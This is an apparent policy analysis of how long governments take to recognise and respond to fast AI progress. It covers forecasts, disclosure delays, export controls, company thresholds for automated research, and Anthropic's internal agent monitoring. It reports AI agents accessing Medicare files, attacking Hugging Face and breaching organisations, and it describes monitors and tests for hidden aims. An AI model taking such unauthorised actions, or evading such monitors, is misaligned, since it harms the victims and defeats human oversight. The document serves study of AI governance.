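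METR's report does not measure this step. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that the report covers only the automation of AI research. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence often accept that AI will automate its own development, but think progress in other fields will depend on collecting data there. If they are right, even a very fast superhuman researcher could be held up by the time a court case or a medical treatment takes to produce a result.

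The AI Futures Model has no such delay because it assumes that data gathering keeps pace with progress in algorithms. The AI Futures Project describes the model's translation from research ability to general ability as very rough, and METR's report gives people who doubted that step before November no new reason to accept it. But Tadepalli does not estimate how long the data would take to collect and admits to not having thought enough about the bottleneck to enter the debate. Companies whose models already work alongside lawyers and doctors may have gathered much of the data before a superhuman researcher exists. The argument makes a longer window plausible but does not show whether the delay would add six months or ten years.

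Commentators have made the disagreement look larger by using "superintelligence" for different things. Tadepalli says the November update predicts superintelligence in 2027, but its forecast for that year is AI that matches or exceeds top experts. Zvi Mowshowitz applies the word even to an AI that can take over only AI research. He puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and expects broader superintelligence to follow quickly. By his definition, the period between AGI and superintelligence ends, or nearly ends, when the AI Futures Project would say the intelligence explosion was just beginning.

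Naam's evidence that agents do much worse on real work than on benchmarks is a good objection to forecasts that extend the time-horizon trend. But the AI Futures Model uses that trend directly only to predict when the automated coder will arrive, and since August it has given more weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up coding. Naam's data could therefore move the predicted start of the window several years later without making the window any longer.

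In the model, the cases with the least warning also tend to have the shortest windows. Among simulations that reach the superhuman coder in 2027, 35 per cent have a *b* below the AI 2027 value, about twice the share in all simulations. Kokotajlo isn't sure this pattern is right, because if the first milestones come late, companies will have far more computing power by then and the takeoff could be extremely fast.

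All the November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Until August the forecasters had not settled whether their figures allowed for a slowdown, and some had assumed there wouldn't be one. The assumption may be false. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a voluntary slowdown, while Huang and President Trump opposed it. The forecasts are still useful to governments because they estimate how long the window would be if governments and companies did nothing to lengthen it.

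### Slow forecasts

The 2022 survey comes closest to a broad forecast of a long window. It gives a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI and a 60 per cent chance within 30, which implies a median of probably a couple of decades. Hardly anyone at the AI Futures Project would accept that about 40 per cent of the probability lies beyond 30 years.

Surveyed researchers outnumber the AI Futures Project's forecasters, and they are not all committed to one model. But most had probably given the question little thought. The AI Futures Project points to the 2023 survey, where answers about AGI changed a great deal depending on whether researchers were asked for the probability of AGI by a given year or the year by which it would reach a given probability. The questions about the time from AGI to superintelligence use fixed periods of 2 and 30 years. Offering 2,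 5 and 10 years might well have produced different forecasts, since anything under ten years seems quick next to 30. The answers also date from before the release of ChatGPT. Researchers now expect human-level AI much sooner than they did then, and they may also have changed their minds about how quickly superintelligence would follow.

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute piloted a more useful kind of survey question with eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. They asked participants to suppose that AI had matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027, and then to estimate the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast. This question separates the acceleration from the date of AGI and ties it to an observable test result. Eighteen people are too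 few to represent expert opinion, but a larger survey could use the same design.

Others who expect a long window tend not to give numbers. Leicht, for example, expects it to last years but gives no median or range, so his view is harder to test than the AI Futures Project's. If superintelligence arrived 18 months after AGI, Lifland's forecast would look good, but Leicht could reasonably say that 18 months was close to what he meant by years. The two sides would be much easier to compare if a sceptic gave even a rough probability of a window under two years.

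Modelled forecasts can also seem to agree more than they do. The old and new AI Futures models share authors, and Davidson's toy model appears in the same November update as one of several methods. Most of these methods treat progress to superintelligence as a continuation of AI research, with no separate limit from events outside the laboratory. If that assumption is wrong, those methods will all err in the same direction. In August Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of estimating when the automated coder would arrive gave him basically the same answer. He had chosen the inputs for all three, and the group acknowledged that its existing views might have biased such choices.

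### How AI 2027 has done so far

In its first grading of *AI 2027*, which covered the predictions for 2025, the AI Futures Project estimated that real progress was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Critics noticed that benchmark scores and data-centre construction accounted for most of that figure. The speed-up of AI research by AI, the measure closest to an intelligence explosion, had reached only 17 per cent of what the scenario predicted.

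By August 2026 the overall figure was between 70 and 90 per cent, depending on which measures the group included and how it combined them. Company revenue had risen above the prediction. The largest quantitative miss was public attention to AI, which had grown much less than predicted. The scenario also had the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which had not happened. The group graded its own work, but it published the measures on which it had done badly.

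Lifland and colleagues then completely changed their verdict on research speed, calculating that the acceleration METR attributes to AI is five months ahead of the scenario. Some of the change since the first grading may be real, since Anthropic's newest internal models are much better than those of 2025. Some of it comes from replacing the group's own low estimate with METR's higher one. At the low end of METR's range, AI would be speeding up progress only about 1.2 times, while the scenario had it speeding up software research 1.5 times by early 2026. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, but at that low end the world would probably still be behind the scenario.

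The grades provide little evidence about the length of the window, whichever reading is right. Every graded prediction concerns progress towards automated coding, and no company has yet gone from automated coding to superintelligence. If the takeoff ran at 75 per cent of the predicted pace, as much of the progress so far has, it would take 16 months instead of 12. But a forecaster could be right about revenue, benchmarks and data centres and still be wrong by a factor of ten about the speed of progress once AI does all the research. Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff than on dates. In December 2025 he expected little evidence about takeoff speed to emerge in the following year and thought the dispute was mainly over how to model it.

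The step from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher will be the first part of the period between AGI and superintelligence for which forecasts can be checked. *AI 2027* forecasts that this step will take four months and that superintelligence will follow about eight months later.

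## What governments can see and how long they take to act

If the timing in *AI 2027* is right, governments will have about 12 months to act. In the first section's example, which used invented delays, they needed 27 months. Recent reporting laws and the incidents of 2026 provide some real delays, though most come from events far less serious than the arrival of AGI.

### What companies have to tell governments

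California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with more than a set amount of computing power. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model, for example, generally counts only if someone is hurt or killed.

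The law also covers models that a company has built but not released. About every three months, the developer sends the same office a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a developer found that AI had doubled the pace of its research, it would have to report the finding only if it was part of such an assessment. California may pass the summaries on to the federal government but does not have to.

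New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state revised it to follow the Californian law closely, but set a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

EU officials can learn that a model exists before it is finished. Under the AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a threshold of training compute. The EU's code of practice adds detail for the companies that have signed it, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta. They must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and a serious cybersecurity breach within 5 days. They must also estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their existing models have reached. For an official who wants advance warning of AGI, that estimate is probably more useful than any incident report, even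 though it is only the company's own forecast. Companies don't have to submit the full report on a model's risks until they put the model on the market.

Government testers in Britain and the United States can test models directly only if companies offer them. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements and has no legal power to demand one. The American executive order of June 2026 works similarly. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it the administration's first direct engagement with testing before deployment. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order's 30-day review comes before a model goes to "trusted partners", whom officials help to choose.

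A review 30 days before release can come late. Anthropic's Model 2, one of the systems METR examined, finished training in July and was still unreleased in early November. A government relying on such a review might not have seen Model 2 until October, more than two months after Anthropic could start using it for research.

### How long disclosure took in 2026

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. The table compares this case with two others.

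| Incident | When it happened | Who disclosed it, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare files | 18 June | OpenAI to the Australian government, 10 September | 84 days |
| Hugging Face attack | 11–13 July | Hugging Face to the public, 16 July | 3 to 5 days |
| Hugging Face attack | 11–13 July | OpenAI to the public, 21 July | 8 to 10 days |
| Breaches of three organisations by Anthropic's models | From April | Anthropic to the public, 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |

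Hugging Face noticed the attack and announced it within days, which probably gave OpenAI an event to look for in its own records. When no victim discloses an incident, officials depend on the developer to find and report it.

Most of the delay in the Medicare case came before OpenAI discovered the incident. Depending on the day in August when OpenAI found out, discovery took 44 to 74 days and telling the government took another 10 to 40. All the legal deadlines start at discovery. If California's 15-day limit had applied, the report would have been due between 16 August and 15 September, so OpenAI might have met it. A report made at New York's 72-hour limit would still have reached the government 47 to 77 days after the incident. Neither law would have required a report to Australia, and California's would probably not have treated the incident as critical.

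The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) reports that Democratic committee leaders in the House have asked five AI companies to meet an even shorter deadline, reporting incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. A shorter deadline doesn't reduce the weeks that pass before a company detects an incident, which depend on how closely it monitors its own agents.

The first disclosure can also leave out what outsiders most need to know. Anthropic revealed on 9 October that one of its incidents involved a state government's website. The company did not confirm that the state was Georgia until 26 October (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

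### Recognising a new capability

Recognising that an AI system has become good enough to do research should take longer than recognising a break-in, because only the break-in has a date, a log entry and usually a victim. The best recent example of this delay is the 13 months between the start of Anthropic's acceleration and METR's estimate of it.

California's three-monthly summaries would probably not have shortened this much. Anthropic itself had not recognised the change by August, so an honest summary would have repeated the mistake. Government investigators working inside the company might have recognised it in about six months. That estimate allows three months, the minimum, for a doubled pace to show up in the data, and 11 weeks for an investigation like METR's. It is therefore optimistic, and it also assumes that the investigators arrive early and can read the evidence that Anthropic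 redacted from METR's report.

Securities law also made some information public. Anthropic acknowledged in a share filing in November that it had reached its threshold. The filing had already warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" when it became public on 26 October. A company that is not selling shares to the public does not have to make such disclosures.

Officials then have to accept what they learn, and it is harder to say when that happens. In September President Trump dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax", according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau et al., 2026), but on the 29th he signed an accord with AI companies on the safety of their most advanced models. *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (STL.News, 2026) reports that on the same day he ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial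 Intelligence" in most official documents. Because the term now covers AI as ordinary as a spam filter, the American government cannot easily use it to announce that superintelligence has arrived.

### How long laws take

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Parliament and the member states added them during the negotiations. The Act came into force in August 2024, the duties for general-purpose models began a year later, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026.

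The whole process took 63 months, but nobody was trying to regulate such models in 2021, so it is fairer to count from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which gives 44 months. The EU spent 20 of these reaching a decision and 24 putting it into effect. During those 24 months, companies prepared, the Commission built up its AI Office, and experts wrote the code of practice.

Governments can postpone rules even after agreeing when they will start. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to December 2027. It also moved the date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. The main reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. The EU passed the delay eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025, which is very fast for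 European legislation, but many companies wanted it and nobody had to build anything to carry it out.

American states have moved faster than the EU:

| Rule | First proposed | Takes effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| SB 53, counted from an earlier bill that the governor vetoed | February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
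| EU enforcement over general-purpose models, counted from ChatGPT | November 2022 | August 2026 | 44 months |
| EU enforcement over general-purpose models, counted from the Commission's proposal | April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 months |
| Most EU duties for high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 months |

The state laws are also much simpler, because they mostly require companies to publish and report things they already know. A government that wants to check this information needs trained auditors and access to the models. Illinois will require audits of AI developers, but not until 2028. If the AI Futures Project is right to expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the first audit will begin after the period between AGI and superintelligence has started.

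Congress has passed no comparable law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

Democrats won control of Congress in the elections of 3 November, but passing a law is no easier than before. Lau and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that they will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They need 60 votes in the Senate to get most bills past a filibuster, and about 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate to override a veto. According to the National Law Review, many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election.

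Public attention may now be less of an obstacle. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The poll suggests that AI became important to many voters earlier than Leicht expected, although it does not separate fears about advanced AI from anger about local data centres.

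### The export controls of June 2026

The US government can act much faster when it does not need a new law. On Friday 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply and suspended both models for all users. Researchers at Amazon had found a possible way around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive discussed it with officials that day.

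When the government wanted to stop an AI release on 12 June, officials used export controls because they had no better power available. Trump had planned to sign a broader executive order on AI on 21 May, but postponed it because he did not like "certain aspects". Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) says that his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders had reportedly called him. The version he signed on 2 June contained no way to stop a release and gave agencies 60 days to work out parts of the new arrangement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026).

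The decision was quick but not especially careful. Agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable and approved it for launch only days before, people close to the matter told The Irish Times. The freeze did not apply to OpenAI's models, which had shown comparable capabilities. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs CSET, called export control "very poorly suited" to the purpose, because it kept the models from allies who were supposed to be using them for cyber defence. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts" (Associated Press, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026).

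The controls lasted 18 days. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and withdrew the controls on 30 June. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with officials on standards for future models, and tell the government about malicious activity. Frenkel and Swanson's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models* notes that the Commerce Department kept the right to reconsider.

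After that, a government request was enough for OpenAI to put off the full public launch of GPT-5.6. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) describes the new system as a voluntary framework backed by the threat of immediate export controls. In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies could use new models before everyone else, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, treats this as a shift of power from the companies to the government. The White House disputed part of the account. An official quoted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) said that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

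These measures controlled who could use a model, but would have done much less to slow research on the next one. Frenkel and Swanson write that the June controls could have caused significant problems for Anthropic's technology development, presumably because they locked out foreign staff as well as customers. But American staff could still have used Mythos 5 to help build its successor, and a control on wide release does not affect a model that its developer never meant to release.

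### The response to the summer's incidents

The Hugging Face attack tested how governments react to a shock. The table measures time from 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible for it, and includes deadlines that have not yet passed.

| Date | American response | Days after disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2026 | Two members of Congress introduce a bill to allow shutdowns of AI systems | 2 |
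| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord | 70 |
| 4 October | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | 75 |
| By 15 October | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sends subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic | 86 |
| 16 October | Three federal agencies publish ten voluntary practices for handling incidents | 87 |
| 31 December | Companies are due to have hired external auditors | 163 |
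| 31 January 2027 | Companies are due to have minimum internal controls | 194 |
| About 1 February 2027 | The Super Intelligence Force is due to report | 195 |

The bill was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It might not have covered the attack that prompted it, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others.

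The accord comes closest to an actual control. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk. Their companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor, and a board committee to review the auditor's findings. According to *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (Baker Botts, 2026), the controls cover training as well as deployment, so they could apply to models that the public has not seen. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism.

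The signatories had no firm dates until 3 December, when officials and company representatives met to set some. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the deadlines shown in the table. If the companies meet them, even a voluntary control will have taken more than six months from the disclosure.

The Super Intelligence Force is a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) says the task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role. It will also review how companies report incidents and what the government could do with its existing powers. Slowing AI down does not seem to be a priority. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) quotes Clayton as saying, "The risk of not being first is high," and reports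 that Trump insisted the task force keep the United States in first place.

The FTC could investigate under its existing powers. It asked for documents on recent incidents and the companies' safeguards, and later in October demanded that Anthropic executives testify. Its inquiry concerns consumer protection. It may reveal a good deal about what the companies knew, but it was not meant to measure how fast AI is improving.

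The United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents on 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping. Eight days later, the details were still to come. Stan (2026) reported in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* that Washington planned to propose a system for warning China about serious incidents, so that both governments could act before a problem spread. Trump had said the previous week that he did not want a safety agreement with Beijing.

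Congress may soon learn more, because Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas once the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the investigations they have promised. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI safety caucus. They plan to use their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out quickly what caused an incident and advise Congress how to respond. These steps should shorten the recognition delay, but they won't be enough on their own to control AI.

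### The bank rescue of 2008

Legislatures can also act within weeks. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Three days later Henry Paulson, the US Treasury secretary, and Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve, asked congressional leaders for help. Paulson soon sent Congress a three-page proposal for a $700 billion fund. The House rejected a fuller version on 29 September and share prices plunged. It passed a revised bill on 3 October, and President Bush signed it that afternoon, 18 days after Lehman filed for bankruptcy. The first banks received money on 28 October, 43 days after the filing.

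Several things made this possible. Falling share prices and bankruptcies made it clear that large banks were failing. Officials already had a plan to work from, because Treasury staff had set out ways to rescue the banks in an April memo nicknamed "Break the Glass". The Federal Reserve could act without waiting for Congress, and it used a power dating from the 1930s to lend the insurer AIG $85 billion the day after Lehman's bankruptcy. The new law also gave Paulson wide discretion, so he did not have to go back to Congress when he decided to buy shares in banks rather than their bad loans.

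The 18 days leave out a long period in which officials underestimated the problem. In March 2007 Bernanke told Congress that the trouble in risky mortgages seemed likely to be contained. By August, banks were struggling to value investments based on those mortgages, and the French bank BNP Paribas had frozen three funds. The rescue law came almost 14 months later, and nearly all of that time was recognition delay. Permanent reform took much longer. Obama signed the main law on financial regulation in July 2010, 22 months after Lehman's bankruptcy, and banks did not have to comply with the Volcker rule, its limit on risky trading, until July 2015.

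A similar emergency law for AI would need a shock that nobody could dispute. The Hugging Face attack was serious enough to produce a bill within two days, but most voters lost nothing by it, and officials still disagreed about whether AI development should slow down. The Treasury was also offering money that most banks badly needed, whereas a government that wanted to halt AI research would be asking companies to give something up, and they would probably resist.

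The bank rescue also worked after the damage had begun, because money could restore confidence in a bank that was close to failing. AI controls imposed 18 days after an undeniable disaster might come too late to help. The most applicable lesson from the rescue is that it helps to have a plan and legal powers in place before an emergency.

### How long each delay is likely to be

| Delay | Shortest | Longest | Based on |
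|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising an incident | 3 days | About 4 months | Hugging Face; Anthropic's earliest breach |
| Recognising a new capability | About 6 months | 13 months or more | Estimate for government investigators; METR's report on Anthropic |
| Acting under an existing power | Less than a day | Several weeks | Export controls on Anthropic; inquiries such as the FTC's |
| Passing and applying an emergency law | 18 days | 6 weeks | Bank rescue |
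| Agreeing and applying voluntary controls | About 6 months | Unknown | White House accord |
| Passing and applying an ordinary law | 12 months | 44 months | California's SB 53; EU AI Act |

For AGI, the recognition delay is more likely to resemble the 6 to 13 months for a new capability than the few days for an obvious break-in. It could be much longer if officials wait for experts to agree that the system is AGI. The response delay depends mostly on whether the government already has a suitable legal power. A government that has one can act in under a month, while one that has to pass an ordinary law should expect to take one to four years.

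Together, the two delays total 6 to 14 months if a government already has a suitable power, and 18 to 57 months if it needs a new law. The 27 months in the first section's example are therefore reasonable for a government that starts without a suitable power, and rather fast by European standards. If the window lasts 12 months, any ordinary law in these ranges would come too late. A government could impose controls in time under an existing power, but only if officials recognised the change within about 11 months, and no government yet has a power designed to slow AI research inside a company.

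## Triggers and controls set in advance

A government with the power to slow AI research inside a company would still need to know when to use it. A narrow trigger that officials can check, such as whether a company made two years' worth of progress in the past 12 months, would work better than the arrival of AGI. People could argue about whether AGI had arrived for longer than the period between AGI and superintelligence lasts.

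Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, described this approach for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a given dangerous ability. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company delays the model's release or its further development. Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. People who doubt that such a model is coming can make the same promise as people who expect it next year, because the promise requires little of them until the ability appears.

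### The five parts of a trigger

The **indicator** is the quantity someone measures. It should change before the danger arrives, so the share of AI research done by AI is a better choice than the unemployment rate.

The **threshold** is the value that triggers the action, and it needs a rule for doubtful cases. METR's central estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was just below 2, but the range extended well above 2. On this evidence, a law that applied once the central estimate reached 2 would not have covered Anthropic, while a law that applied unless the company could show it was below 2 would have.

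Someone then has to decide whether the indicator has passed the threshold. A company that makes this decision about its own system has the best data but also the most to lose if the answer is yes.

The **action** has to work on the day someone orders it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had built filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, but did not apply them to its contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. The company failed to notice for most of a year, so a government should probably test its controls before it needs them.

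Someone needs the power to waive the action a trigger requires, because alarms are sometimes false. If the company bound by the trigger holds that power, the commitment will last only as long as the company wants to keep it.

### Thresholds at three AI companies

OpenAI said in 2023 that it would watch for AI that improves itself because a "concentrated burst of capability gains" could happen too fast for people to anticipate and react to. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes the passage. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each since set two kinds of threshold for AI research, one for what a model can do and the other for how fast the company's AI is improving.

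The table uses Anthropic's policy as it stood in November 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so the wording of OpenAI's framework may have changed or may still change.

| Company | What the model can do | How fast AI is improving |
|---|---|---|
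| Anthropic | Replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost | "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years" |
| OpenAI | Work as a superhuman research scientist | A "generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind | "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" at similar cost | Progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates |

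OpenAI also has a lower threshold, for a model that helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would.

These thresholds differ widely. If a company's pace had doubled and kept rising by 10 per cent a month, it would take almost ten more months to reach five times the old pace, and OpenAI would then wait several months to see whether the increase lasted. Google DeepMind gives no number, so its staff have to decide what "substantially" means. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon says the model has reached neither threshold, and it estimates a chance of about 31 per cent that Google will report a crossing before the end of 2027. Anthropic had reported a crossing by November 2026, and the difference may be due as much to the thresholds as to the two companies' research.

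The promised actions also differ. OpenAI's 2025 framework is the strictest as written, because it requires the company to halt development at the higher threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI's own leaders make that decision, and they may relax the requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind has also warned that its adoption of its framework may depend on what other developers do.

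### RAND's suggested triggers

Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for governments: AI that can complete multiweek software projects autonomously, and AI that has "substantially automated" more than 50 per cent of AI research. In response, officials would only revise any plans that assumed AGI was a long way off, so a false alarm would waste some planning work and nobody would need a waiver.

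Whether the 50 per cent trigger has already gone off depends on the meaning of "substantially automated". Anthropic grades its research tasks on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives enough of the August results to try three readings:

| What counts as automated | Share of Anthropic's AI research | Over 50 per cent? |
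|---|---|---|
| AI at least collaborates | More than 90% | Yes |
| AI completes most of the task under human oversight (AL4) | 26% | No |
| AI works fully autonomously (AL5) | No measured area | No |

On the middle reading, which is closest to ordinary usage, Claude's share rose by about four percentage points a month between February and August. At that rate it would pass 50 per cent around February 2027. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from the same data that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027. But RAND's trigger refers to AI research in general, and no other company publishes a figure measured on this scale.

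The software trigger has a similar gap because it doesn't specify a success rate. If METR's trend holds, models will succeed at about half of two-week test tasks by around March 2027. They might not reliably complete real two-week projects until much later, since OpenAI's agents still often fail at half a day's work.

### Anthropic's threshold in 2026

Anthropic's threshold is the only one of these that a company has publicly said it has met, so it is the best evidence of how a trigger works in practice.

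Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause nine months before it reported meeting the threshold.

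Anthropic issued a risk report the same month, putting the risk of catastrophe from automated research at "very low". METR concluded in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this. By August, Anthropic had changed the threshold, a revision listed in the contents of its next *Risk Report* (2026). One likely reason was that the old measurements no longer worked. A blogger who read all 186 pages noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) that the company's best task-based tests had saturated, and that it now called the risk "low" with noticeably less conviction.

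To meet the revised threshold, the pace of progress must double, automation must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic compares its progress with what it would expect if AI made no significant contribution, and with its fastest sustained progress before AI contributed significantly. Anthropic can act if it observes or expects a doubling.

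The option to act on an expectation matters because the average for the year is well below the current pace if the pace is rising every month.

#### The August reading

The August report covered models up to 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just under 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

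METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was a defensible reading of the central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was of it.

METR thought it plausible that the July models had crossed this "early warning threshold", but in its review of 5 November it also agreed with Anthropic that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. The threshold measures how fast AI is improving, and a fast-improving model can still be too weak or too well guarded to cause a catastrophe. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold.

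Ajeya Cotra of METR went further the same month. She wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold, based on her colleagues' report on acceleration and the wording of the company's policy. Her assessment was as of October, when newer models existed.

#### What Anthropic did next

On 10 November, Anthropic updated its share filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The technical document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, had said that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

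The announcement came 118 days after the last date the August report covered. If the July models had already crossed the threshold, the company took nearly four months to say so. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website. Outsiders also cannot check the decision, because it relies on forecasts and METR had to leave forecasts of future models' results out of its public report.

The filing committed Anthropic to further reports, and the company said it was "evaluating the implications". Its policy sets out what it plans to have in place by this stage:

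- records of all critical AI development, with AI systems checking them for threats from staff and from other AI systems,
- ambitious research into security,
- systematic tests of whether its models have hidden or unwanted aims,
- in-house testers who find more ways around its safeguards than all the outsiders it rewards for finding them.

Anthropic reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it completed at least one of these, the work on in-house testing, on 6 October, almost three months ahead of its target. The monitoring was partly running by August, when about 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform. Business Today reports that an automated monitor checked every action before it was taken and blocked about one decision in 47,000, and that around 50 serious cases a week went to human reviewers. These figures show the scale of the system but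 not how many harmful actions it misses.

None of the planned measures requires the company to slow down. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that a company that stops alone may only give the lead to a less careful one. That may be correct, but it means that no single company's policy is a reliable way to slow AI development.

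The threshold was more useful as a source of information. It gave METR a specific claim to check and led Anthropic to make an admission that investors and legislators could read. Without it, the argument about acceleration would probably have stayed as vague as the one about AGI.

### Embedded evaluators

When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed a different part of the August report for METR, Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any of it. It did neither, and asked only for small changes. But an outside review gives weaker assurance if the company can suppress it, even if the company never does.

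Dario Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that companies give evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) develops these proposals into an early outline of the law he wants, with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI.

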